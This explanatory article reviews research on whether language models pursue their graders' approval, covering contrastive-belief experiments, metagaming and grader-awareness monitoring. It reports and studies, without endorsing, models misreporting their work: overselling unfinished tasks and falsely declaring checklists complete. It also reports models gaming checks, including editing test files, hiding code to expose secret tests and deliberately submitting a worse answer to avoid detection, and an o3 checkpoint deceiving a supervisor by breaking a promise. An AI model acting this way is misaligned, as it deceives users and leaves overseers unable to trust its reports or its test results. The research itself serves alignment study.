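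Afterwards, the researchers give the model programming tasks whose prompts don't mention these preferences, and record which style it uses. They chose three pairs of styles in which neither option is more correct: list comprehensions or explicit loops, double or single quotation marks, and code that catches errors or code that stops on an error.

### Why the grader needs a rival

A model that changes its style may not be doing so to please the grader. If graders reward list comprehensions, users may well like them too, so a model whose goal was to help users would also switch. Højmark and colleagues saw this kind of inference in early experiments. They trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU law that required list comprehensions. The model adopted the style because it reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law.

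They solved this problem by giving the grader a rival with the opposite preference. The rival was either the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership or the EU law, which they expected to matter least in programming. They trained two copies of each model. In the first copy's documents, the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$ and the rival $D$ prefers its opposite, $\neg f$. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are swapped. If $R$ is the share of a copy's programs that have the feature, the grader gap is

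$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A fixed preference over outputs predicts a gap of about zero. If a model simply prefers list comprehensions, for example, both copies might use them 80% of the time. If the model follows the grader, the first copy might use them 80% of the time and the second 30%, a gap of 50 percentage points. If it follows the rival, the gap is negative.

Percentage points understate changes in a feature that is already very rare or very common, because its rate has little room to move. For their main coding results, the researchers compare log-odds instead. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rates in the first and second copy, the gap becomes

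$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

On this scale, the difference between 48% and 52% is 0.16, while the difference between 1% and 5% is 1.65.

### A promise to a supervisor

The researchers applied the method to checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run meant to improve the model's capabilities, before any safety training.

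In one of their tests, which concerned honesty, the model has to complete a programming task with a file-editing tool that requires administrator rights. The supervisor grants these rights only if the model promises never to use the tool, so the model can finish the task only by breaking its promise. Before the test, one copy of each checkpoint was trained on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy was trained on documents that reversed these preferences. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, based on about 300 runs per copy. The log-odds in the last column were calculated from the rounded percentages.

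| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

For the late checkpoint, the odds of breaking the promise are $0.87/0.13 = 6.69$ in one copy and $0.09/0.91 = 0.099$ in the other. Their natural logarithms are 1.90 and −2.31, which differ by 4.21.

The late checkpoint had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it trained on any documents, so the belief that the grader rewards completion did not make it dishonest. The belief that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its word about nine times in ten, even though the leadership in those documents wanted the task finished. Both copies of the early checkpoint broke the promise much less often than the original. The researchers suspect that reading so much about promises and honesty made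 both copies more honest, whatever the documents said the grader rewards.

In a second test, the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

In a transcript the researchers selected as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, even if the agent had finished the task. It then reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, and that it would fail them if it gave up. It called its plan "explicit deception", made the promise and used the tool.

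### Does the grader gap grow with training?

To test whether the effect extends to style, Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each of four o3 checkpoints, one for every combination of three style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 programming evaluations. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoint to the late one against all three rivals, with an estimated probability of a real increase close to 100% in each case. The gap changed much less when the grader was not involved, for example when users disagreed with the leadership, so training had not simply made the model more responsive to everyone's wishes.

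The increase was clear on short Python problems and on the promise task. The gap between grader and users probably shrank on ethical dilemmas that also called for some code (the estimated probability that it grew was 17%), and the evidence was mixed on longer programming exercises. The researchers do not know why these last two tasks differed. The tasks may prompt less thought about grading, or the models may recall the documents less often while working on them.

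Recall could also explain part of the increase, because later checkpoints mentioned the documents' contents more often in their reasoning. On ten of the evaluations, among the 20% of runs with the longest reasoning, the share that mentioned those contents rose from about 1% to 11%. The gap still grew on average when the researchers analyzed only runs in which the model recalled a preference correctly. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's runs on each of those ten evaluations, so the check is weaker than it appears from its statistics.

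When the models did mention a preference from the documents, it was almost always the grader's. In one transcript, the late checkpoint used single quotation marks because it believed the grader rewarded them, without recalling that the leadership wanted double ones. Many of the coding results may therefore show that the model thought of graders more readily as training went on, not that it weighed its developer's wishes against the grader's and chose the grader's.

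### Models with known aims

Nobody knows in advance what o3 is trying to achieve, so the team also tested the method on models whose aims they had set. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, the users and the leadership respectively. To make the training examples, they told the model to serve one of these parties in a workspace where the three disagreed, and kept the runs in which it did. They then had the model's reasoning rewritten to present serving that party as its own aim.

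On short Python problems, every version favoured the authority it had learned to please. The grader-pleasing version favoured the grader over users by 81 points on list comprehensions. On the other three sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version and to the original gpt-oss-120b's existing preference for the grader. The user-pleasing version had still moved towards users compared with the original, so the method seems better at detecting a change in a model than at establishing whom it favours overall.

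Redwood Research supplied two models for a more independent test. It had trained them on programming tasks with unit tests, and they had learned to get their solutions accepted by editing the test files. On list comprehensions in short Python problems, the average grader gap rose from 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the version that had learned to cheat, but only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. This fits Redwood's impression that the gpt-oss model had absorbed the training more strongly.

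The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, and choosing list comprehensions over loops does not help a model edit them, so a narrow habit of tampering with test files would not explain the larger gap. Learning to cheat seems to have made the gpt-oss model more responsive to whatever it believed the grader wanted.

### How much weight the measurement can bear

Some of the instilled preferences are more plausible for a grader than for other authorities. A grader might check quotation marks, for example, but OpenAI's leadership is less likely to care about them. A model with more experience of graders might therefore find the documents about graders more credible than the others, which would increase the gap without any change in the model's goals. To test this, Højmark and colleagues asked the early and late checkpoints to rate the realism of 300 documents about each authority on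 a scale from 1 to 20. The late checkpoint's ratings were 0.2 to 0.9 points lower, and the drop was not clearly larger for the other authorities than for the grader. The researchers consider this weak evidence because a model's rating of a document may not reflect how deeply it absorbs the contents.

Programming might also bring graders to mind more readily than users or executives. The researchers suggest comparing the grader with PEP 8, Python's official style guide, but have not done so. They point out that the gap also grew on many tasks that were more about ethical conflicts than routine programming.

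Another concern is that prompts and documents gave conflicting results for o3. Both checkpoints favoured the grader when the prompt stated its preference, but the late one did not do so consistently more than the early one. The researchers blame the prompts, partly because the late checkpoint reasoned more about being tested and followed instructions less well in general. They also expected reward-seeking to grow with training, and only the document results showed this. Preferring the documents for that reason is somewhat circular. The results for the models with known aims are a better reason to trust the documents.

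The study has other limits. Training on documents produces a new model, and the researchers did not broadly check whether it differs from the original in other ways. They also had to revise their training procedure many times before it worked reliably, so a gap of zero in a future model might only mean that the model had not come to believe the documents. The evidence of growth comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short.

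The grader gap also cannot show whether a model values a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else, because either motive would produce the same gap.

Finally, the grader in the documents was an automated system for scoring code, so the experiment did not test whether models would treat human raters the same way. People's preferences are less uniform than a script's scoring rules, and a model has to infer them from weaker clues.

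### A model taught to exploit its reward model

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) had already used invented documents to study beliefs about reward models, which are closer to human ratings than a code grader is. The documents led a model to believe that reward models give high scores to answers with certain flaws. The Anthropic researchers then trained it to exploit some of these supposed errors, and it went on to exploit others that it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting.

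Separately learned habits would not have extended to these other errors, so the model must have combined its beliefs about reward models with a general tendency to give them what they like. This is a clear case of a model acting on what it believes a rater prefers. But the tendency came from deliberate training, so the result shows that a model can acquire it, not that ordinary RLHF produces it. Højmark and colleagues' results for o3 complement this one, because nobody had set out to make o3 follow its grader.

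The Anthropic team also tested whether an audit could uncover such an objective. Four groups investigated the model without knowing how it had been made. Three identified the objective, using methods that included searching the training data, probing the model's behaviour and examining its internal features. The fourth, which could question the model but not see its weights or training data, did not identify it. Someone who can only converse with a model may therefore not notice that it is catering to a reward model.

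### Unprompted reasoning about graders

In these experiments, researchers gave the models beliefs about graders, but models also come to think about graders on their own. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied the written reasoning of checkpoints from the same o3 run. They use "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of a task, such as hidden tests or a possible monitor. The word comes from tabletop games, where players metagame by using knowledge their characters wouldn't have.

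Metagaming increased during this run on both capability and alignment tests. In the alignment tests, the share of runs in which the model said it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, though it had not trained on such tests. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because in the task about falsifying reports, metagaming grew steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

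Incentives also affected how often the model referred to being evaluated. According to the prompt in one test, developers would not deploy the model if it scored above a certain threshold, which gave it a reason to score badly on purpose. References to being evaluated became more common over training in this version, but not in a version where scoring below the threshold would block deployment and the model had no such reason.

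A model could work out what a grader rewards and then not act on it. In one test, o3 reasoned more and more about what might earn a reward, but by the end of the run its rate of misaligned actions was close to where it had started. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the late checkpoint did act on such reasoning. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata indicated that a grader would reward an even one. The checkpoint reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4.

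Safety training had mixed effects. The table compares the late checkpoint with the o3 that OpenAI released.

| Test | Runs with metagaming | Runs with misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible programming task | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not reported |
| Incentive to score badly | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Incentive to falsify reports | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya note two possible explanations for the apparent success in the last row. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may still think about its graders without writing this down.

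Metagaming appears to be rare in everyday use. In samples of real traffic, OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of internal conversations with its programming tool Codex and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies. These figures include only metagaming that is explicit in the model's reasoning, and they come from different models, so they are not comparable.

### Awareness of graders inside Claude

A model's internal activity may reveal thoughts about graders that it does not write down. Anthropic looks for these and reports its findings in system cards, the documents that accompany its new models. Højmark and colleagues summarise two findings for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. Early in training, the model speculated about what a grader would probably check and tailored its output to match. A monitor that reads internal activity also detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled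 reinforcement learning episodes, in cases where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 followed in June. According to a summary by the agency Digital Applied (2026), about 24% of training episodes in programming environments with a high risk of grader exploitation showed hidden awareness of grading, and in 6% the awareness was actively exploitative. Because these percentages describe selected high-risk environments, they do not show that grader awareness had become five times as common since Opus 4.8.

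A model could be aware of a grader without acting on that awareness, so Anthropic also suppressed the internal pattern that represents the grader in Fable 5. Højmark and colleagues report that this changed the model's behaviour and lowered the reward it earned in training. Most of the changes were superficial, with the model showing fewer of the habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, and Anthropic saw no serious increase in misaligned behaviour. The pattern was also less active in deployment than in the training environments.

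This finding makes it harder to separate a preference for certain text from an interest in the rater. Some of Fable 5's stylistic habits depended partly on a representation of the grader, so a habit that looks like style may exist because the model expects someone to grade it. But suppressing that representation may have removed only a cue that triggers the habit, as a pupil might write neatly whenever a page looks like an exam paper, so the result does not show that the model works out what its grader wants each time.

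### Following a preference is less than changing a belief

The contrastive experiments are stronger evidence than sycophancy that models use beliefs about their raters. Both copies of a model received the same tasks but had learned different things about the grader. The late o3 checkpoint and the model that had learned to cheat responded strongly to this difference. Neither a fixed preference over outputs nor a simple rule triggered by the prompt would predict that, since the tasks were the same.

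A model that acts on what it believes the rater prefers would behave this way. A grader that likes list comprehensions only has to notice them in the code, and does not need to be misled or to form any other new belief. Under the causal definition of intention, the experiments give no sign that the model intends to change what the grader believes.

A goal about the rating would also explain the results, since a model normally gets a high score by satisfying the grader's taste. Other behaviour points more specifically to that goal. Redwood's models edited the files that tested them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. Højmark and colleagues cite this as an action that unmistakably targets the evaluation and not the task. However, a model can get hold of the tests without persuading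 anyone that a wrong answer is right.

In the promise experiment, the late checkpoint misled the supervisor, rather than the grader, to obtain the editing tool. The grader it had in mind would simply run the code. In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's transcripts, however, o3 considered whether a language model might judge how believable its falsified report was. There o3 was thinking about convincing a grader, but this is weak evidence because it is a single remark in a long, meandering chain of reasoning.

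These models came closest to managing an evaluator's beliefs in an incident from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. According to Højmark and colleagues, it then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Trying to satisfy a preference for good answers cannot explain that choice. Taken at face value, the model's reasoning shows that it intended to influence what someone would believe, at least to avoid detection. But this was one incident, and it does not show whether training on ratings produced the intention or whether the model would have cared about the checker's belief for any reason other than avoiding detection.

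## Do models pursue the rater's approval, or repeat habits that once earned it?

Some models write code differently once they believe their grader rewards a different style. In everyday use, however, models often keep habits that please nobody. A chatbot that was trying to please its user would stop using stock phrases once he said he disliked them, but a chatbot can agree with him, explain why the phrases are irritating, and use them again in its next reply.

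This contrast was central to a 2026 dispute on LessWrong. The writer who began it distinguished reflexes instilled by reward from the flexible pursuit of reward. A reflex stays the same whatever the model learns about its situation, whereas a model pursuing a particular result changes its method when the old one stops working.

Suppose praise raises a typical user's chance of approving a reply from 50% to 70%. One user then says he hates praise, so his chance of approving a flattering reply is perhaps 20%. A model pursuing his approval would stop praising him, but a model that praises by reflex would continue. A reflex can be a fixed preference over outputs or a simple rule triggered by a cue. A model counts as pursuing approval if it follows what it believes the rater prefers, or has a goal about the rater's beliefs or rating.

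Redwood Research similarly defines a motivation as a pattern in a model that favours actions the model believes will lead to a certain result. A change in the model's beliefs should therefore change what it does. The result can be as trivial as a closing bracket after every opening one, so a model can have a motivation in this sense without having a long-term goal.

### Why an undemanding judge might produce reflexes

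The writer suspects that the stock phrases come from AI judges that score replies in training. If the same phrasing earns high scores in almost every conversation, a model can learn to use it everywhere and gains nothing by working out what each reader would like.

The people who write a judge's instructions may well have readers in mind. For example, they might want the model to admit its limits because they think this builds users' trust. But the judge checks only whether the reply admits a limit, so the reward doesn't depend on how the admission affects the reader. The score stays the same even if the admission annoys a particular user.

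If this is right, some AI judging gives models less incentive to influence beliefs than human rating does, because a human annotator's choice depends on what she believes about the answer. The argument is strongest when the judge's instructions list features of the text. It is weaker when the judge must decide whether an answer is correct, since a persuasive answer can change that verdict. The writer also says they don't know what Anthropic's judges assess.

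A model that pursued approval, rather than repeating old habits, might notice that a user distrusts displays of honesty, drop them, and find a subtler way to seem trustworthy to that user. The writer thinks developers could already train a model to do this, but doesn't see current models doing it in ordinary conversation.

### What a user's complaint can show

If a model keeps a habit after a user complains about it, that is good evidence that the model isn't pursuing that user's approval, but weaker evidence that it isn't pursuing anyone's. The late o3 checkpoint often sided with its grader against users, and a model like that would have a reason to keep using a phrase that graders reward, even after a user complained.

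The writer answers that a judge of user satisfaction would see the complaint in the transcript and lower the score, so a model with an accurate idea of that judge would stop too. The model is therefore probably not catering to a judge who cares about the user, but a model catering to a judge that only looks for certain phrases would carry on.

A habit might also persist because the model has poor control over its style, even if it pursues approval when it has time to plan. People who badly want to make a good impression still say "um" after someone has pointed it out.

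A better test would change the model's beliefs about its grader instead of its beliefs about the user. Anthropic did something related when it suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, which weakened some of the model's stylistic habits. The model reportedly seemed to care less about what the grader wanted, rather than looking for another way to satisfy it.

Another result from the same system card, quoted in a discussion of the study by Højmark and colleagues, suggests that features of the setting other than the grader also affect these coding habits. When Anthropic made its training environments look more like real use, some of the habits changed considerably, but awareness of the grader fell modestly at most.

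### Where the two sides agree

A co-author of the reward-seeking study replied that evidence from several models already shows them adapting to what they believe graders want. He thought the writer relied too heavily on personal experience, since other users regularly see models cheat on ordinary programming tasks. One of the writer's main examples was that GPT-5.6 Sol gives good advice on software design without looking for a score to maximise, which the writer took as a sign that skills learned from graded tasks carry over to ungraded ones. The co-author questioned this because he thought developers probably train directly on software design, using AI judges and rubrics.

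The writer accepted that models adapt to what they believe about graders, and said the essay's claim was about when they do so. The co-author found this claim reasonable but much weaker than what the essay had seemed to claim. Both sides can therefore accept that a model may pursue a score in one setting and only repeat habits in another. They still disagree about how often models pursue scores in ordinary use.

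The writer hypothesises that models pursue scores when an episode looks graded, as with exams, benchmark questions and self-contained tasks with a checkable result. Models can often recognise such episodes because real users' messages rarely read like a test. In an informal comparison, the writer gave Claude models a task along with a running score from an AI judge, and they exploited the score's flaws. They produced better work when he removed the score and gave them the judge's rubric as a guide to what he wanted.

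This comparison does not establish that the models' aims had changed. A running score also lets a model learn by trial and error which flaws raise the number, while a rubric gives no such feedback. A model with the same aim in both cases could have exploited the score more than the rubric just because it could learn how.

Supervision may also matter. Graded tasks tend to be long and unsupervised, while a conversation gives the user frequent chances to correct the model. Another participant in the dispute has few complaints about models he watches closely. But when he left them to work until several hundred tests passed, he found that they had made some of the tests pass without solving the problems. An experiment would have to vary the signs of grading and the amount of supervision independently to separate the two explanations.

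The line between reflex and pursuit may also be blurred. More varied training could produce reflexes that respond to more features of a situation, and in familiar settings a model with enough of these reflexes would behave much like one that pursues approval. The difference should be clearest in situations unlike any in training, where there is no reason to expect reflexes to produce the right adjustment.

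### When models oversell their work

Both sides of the dispute discussed Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, in which Ryan Greenblatt describes his experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. When he gave them large tasks, they often left parts undone and said they had finished. In their reports, they listed everything they had done, sometimes with tick marks, and mentioned the gaps vaguely or not at all. They were most likely to skip the harder parts, especially where nobody would immediately notice.

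In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks so that a user could interrupt it. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they ran the old code. In its report, the model presented the old versions as a way to keep the program compatible with earlier code. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not.

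He calls the general pattern "apparent-success-seeking", meaning the model tries to look as if it has done well. But he attributes much of it, perhaps most, to a patchwork of motivations and "subconscious" heuristics, and does not think the models have a coherent misaligned goal. The LessWrong essay classes these problems as reflexes because they persist even when the user clearly dislikes them.

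The models readily admitted the truth when asked, which is evidence against a goal about the user's beliefs. A model that wanted Greenblatt to think the program was finished should have continued to mislead him. However, training may punish a plain lie more than a misleading omission, in which case a model seeking approval would also admit the truth when asked. It is also unclear whether the model recognized that the program was unfinished while writing its report or only noticed when the question made it check.

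Other details are difficult to explain with a single fixed habit. When an AI reviewer pointed out unfinished work, the models often made excuses, such as a time limit that did not exist. They were much more responsive when a human user only hinted that something needed doing. Their behaviour therefore depended on who was checking, but a rule that gives human users more weight than AI reviewers would be enough to produce this difference.

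Greenblatt's attempts to stop the problem provide the best sign of pursuit. He gave the models a checklist and had them declare that they had completed it before they could stop. They skipped steps, recorded problems without fixing them, and sometimes made the declaration when it was false. As he closed one loophole, they tended to find another. This looks like a stable aim that survives changes in method, but the aim may have been to stop working. Opus 4.5 often finished just before it reached the limit on how much text it could handle, and training may have taught it that going over this limit was risky. (Opus 4.6 usually stopped well before its own, larger limit.)

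The reports also misled other AI systems acting as reviewers, which sometimes accepted work that involved cheating. Their assessments could be a poor measure of real progress, partly because the runs that cheated looked better. Greenblatt saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time on some kinds of very difficult tasks. Like the false positive rates in Wen and colleagues' experiment, these observations show that the output convinces evaluators, but they don't show that the model wrote it to convince them.

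Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* offers two explanations of sloppy work other than fitness-seeking. A model may lack good rules of thumb for work that is hard to check, because training gave it little feedback there, or it may not try very hard at such work. A fitness-seeker would typically guess how somebody might check its work and prepare for those checks. If it trusted a description of a new scoring system, it might also adjust without further training. An experimenter could therefore test for fitness-seeking by telling the model which parts of a project a user will inspect. If those parts improve and the rest gets worse, the model is probably working to pass the inspection. If it lacks the skill, the announcement should make little difference.

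One commenter on the LessWrong version of Greenblatt's essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* claimed that current systems do not actively model their training and choose actions to get a high reward. Another thought that Greenblatt had understated the problem, and that the models were trying their best to do whatever training would have rewarded. They added that the behaviour fitted either an aim of getting reward or an aim of producing convincing-looking work. We cannot tell these two aims apart from Greenblatt's examples, because a convincing report usually serves both.

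The essay also describes one person's experience with two models that Anthropic has since replaced. Greenblatt often left them to work alone for long periods on tasks at the edge of their ability, and he expected closely supervised programming to cause far fewer problems. He thought there was about a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year.

### Actions aimed at the grader

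Experiments on reward hacking might reveal a model's aim more clearly than everyday use does, because researchers know what the model was rewarded for. In *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, models that learned to exploit flaws in supervision sometimes exploited different flaws in unfamiliar settings. This suggests that the models had learned something more general than a narrow habit, which would not carry over so easily.

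The models did not necessarily learn a goal about anyone's beliefs. In one sample from the study, a user had said that she agreed with a claim, and the model reasoned that it should agree too, to match "her viewpoint and the prompt". She already held that opinion, and the model did not try to give her a false one. A model might agree with her because it was following what it believed she preferred, or because it had simply learned to agree.

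Højmark and colleagues separate reward hacking from reward-seeking for a similar reason. A model could always skip difficult tests because doing so once earned reward, without considering how anyone will score its work. A reward-seeker might also behave well if it believed that good behaviour earned the most reward. The researchers still expect reward-seeking to be more common among models with sophisticated and varied exploits than among those with a single trick.

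Letting a model choose its grader can provide more direct evidence, because the choice does not change the text of the answer. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor et al., 2025) found that models that had learned reward hacking came to prefer less knowledgeable graders, which a preference for certain prose does not predict. But an ignorant grader is both easier to fool and more likely to give a bad answer a high score, so the models could have a goal about the grader's beliefs or a goal about the rating. They might also have learned to associate ignorant graders with success without learning why.

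Two graders would help to separate these explanations. The first knows little and would believe a wrong answer, but never gives more than five marks out of ten. The second is an expert who would recognise the error but gives everyone nine. If the model's goal is a high score, it should choose the expert. If its goal is for the grader to believe the answer, it should choose the first grader. A model that has merely learned to pick ignorant graders would also choose the first, so the experimenter would need to repeat the test with an expert who is easy to convince on this topic.

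Tampering with a score is even weaker evidence of a goal about beliefs, since a model can change a record without convincing anybody. Højmark and colleagues cite *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024) when discussing a problem with training such behaviour away. The training may change only what a model believes earns reward and leave its underlying preferences unchanged. A model that stops flattering people after such training might therefore have lost the habit, or it might have learned that its current grader dislikes flattery.

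### Could the model be playing a people-pleaser?

Another explanation, the persona explanation, is that a model flatters the people it works for, avoids conflict and exaggerates how well its work is going because it has learned to play a character who would. Post-training makes it respond consistently as a helpful assistant, and many helpful characters in the human writing it learned from do these things.

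This explanation predicts that people-pleasing traits should appear together, including ones that training never rewarded. A model trained to praise poems might also start apologising for things that were not its fault. The evidence that agreement and praise rely on separate internal patterns counts somewhat against the explanation, though one character could still have several mechanisms for pleasing people.

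The persona explanation also predicts that a model will be affected by what it reads about characters like itself. To test this, Anthropic used language models to write two sets of documents about Claude, one in which it often engages in reward hacking and one in which it never does. The documents discuss reward hacking conceptually. Training on either set gives no reward for hacking, so any difference in behaviour between the resulting models would have to come from what they had read. Such a difference would show that a description can instil the behaviour, but not how ordinary models acquired it.

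Some of the evidence fits the persona explanation badly. A human people-pleaser who hears that someone hates flattery will normally stop flattering him, so it seems out of character for a model to keep using a phrase after every complaint about it. There is also no obvious human precedent for stopping work just before a text limit. Reflexes learned in training explain both behaviors more easily.

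Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked for a malicious persona in the o3 run and found none, even when the model took misaligned actions. The model also showed no misaligned behaviour on some of the tests that other researchers use to detect a broader change of character. Its growing focus on graders therefore did not depend on a malicious persona. It could still have come from a people-pleasing one, so this result does not rule out the persona explanation.

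Even if the persona explanation is right, the model may still have a goal. Someone who wants to be liked pays attention to what others think and tries to change it, and a faithful imitation of that person would do the same. But ratings may not have created that goal. Pretraining could have supplied a character who cares about people's opinions, and high ratings could then have made that character more common in the model's replies.

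### An experiment that has yet to be done

To detect a goal about beliefs, an experimenter would have to keep the rater's stated preferences fixed and vary only what convinces her. None of these experiments did that. Williams and colleagues varied what their simulated users wanted to hear, and Højmark and colleagues varied what the grader rewarded. A model that follows preferences would adapt in either case.

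Invented documents could do this. Suppose two copies of a model each read a different set of documents about a group of raters who assess written explanations. In both sets, the raters like worked examples and textbook quotations equally, and their marking scheme gives both the same marks. In the first set, worked examples convince the raters, while quotations leave them doubtful. In the second set, it is the other way round. The marks depend only on the marking scheme, so a doubtful rater gives the same mark as a convinced one.

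Each copy then writes explanations for these raters, with prompts that do not mention what convinces them. If $E$ is the share of explanations that rely on a worked example, the result is

$$\text{belief gap} = E(\text{examples convince}) - E(\text{quotations convince})$$

A second version of the experiment would use the same documents, except that raters give higher marks to explanations they believe. The candidates predict different results for the two versions.

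| | Marks do not depend on belief | Marks depend on belief |
|---|---|---|
| Preference over outputs | No gap | No gap |
| Rule conditioned on the rater | No gap, unless the description triggers a learned rule | Same as in the first version |
| Following the rater's believed preferences | No gap | A gap, if the model infers which explanations she will reward |
| Goal about the rater's beliefs | A gap | A gap |
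| Goal about the rating | No gap | A gap |

The first version is the stricter test because convincing the rater earns the model nothing. If a gap appears only in the second version, the model may be trying to convince the rater in order to get a high rating, or it may just be giving her what it predicts she will reward.

A model that wants people to believe the truth would also choose the more convincing support for a right answer, but it would have no reason to do so for a wrong one. The experiment should therefore include some answers that the model knows are wrong but has to defend. If the model prefers the more convincing support just as strongly for wrong answers as for right ones, it wants its answer believed whether or not it is true.

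The documents might change more than the experimenter intends. For example, a model could infer that raters secretly reward whatever convinces them, despite the marking scheme. To check for this, the experimenter could ask each copy, in separate conversations, to predict what raters will believe and what marks they will give. The two copies should differ only in their predictions about belief. It would also help to include explanations that no rater will read. If the copies still differed on these, the documents had probably made one kind of support come to mind more easily.

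A reader asked whether the method could also measure sycophancy. One of the Højmark team thought it could, and suggested using it for other tendencies that are hard to test because models recognise the test. But he expects that invented documents may stop working on more capable models, which could notice that the supposed facts do not fit the rest of what they know.

The experiment could be fairly small. If models use worked examples about half the time, roughly 390 explanations from each copy would be enough to detect a gap of ten percentage points four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance threshold. It would be better to train several pairs of copies, because even copies trained on the same kind of documents can differ by chance.

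A gap in a finished model would not show where the goal came from. The experimenter could run the same test on checkpoints from before and after training on ratings, and on a model trained only for correctness. If the gap exists before training on ratings, it more likely came from pretraining or the imitation stage. If it grows with training on approval but not with training on correctness, that would be direct evidence that ratings can give a model goals about what its evaluators believe.
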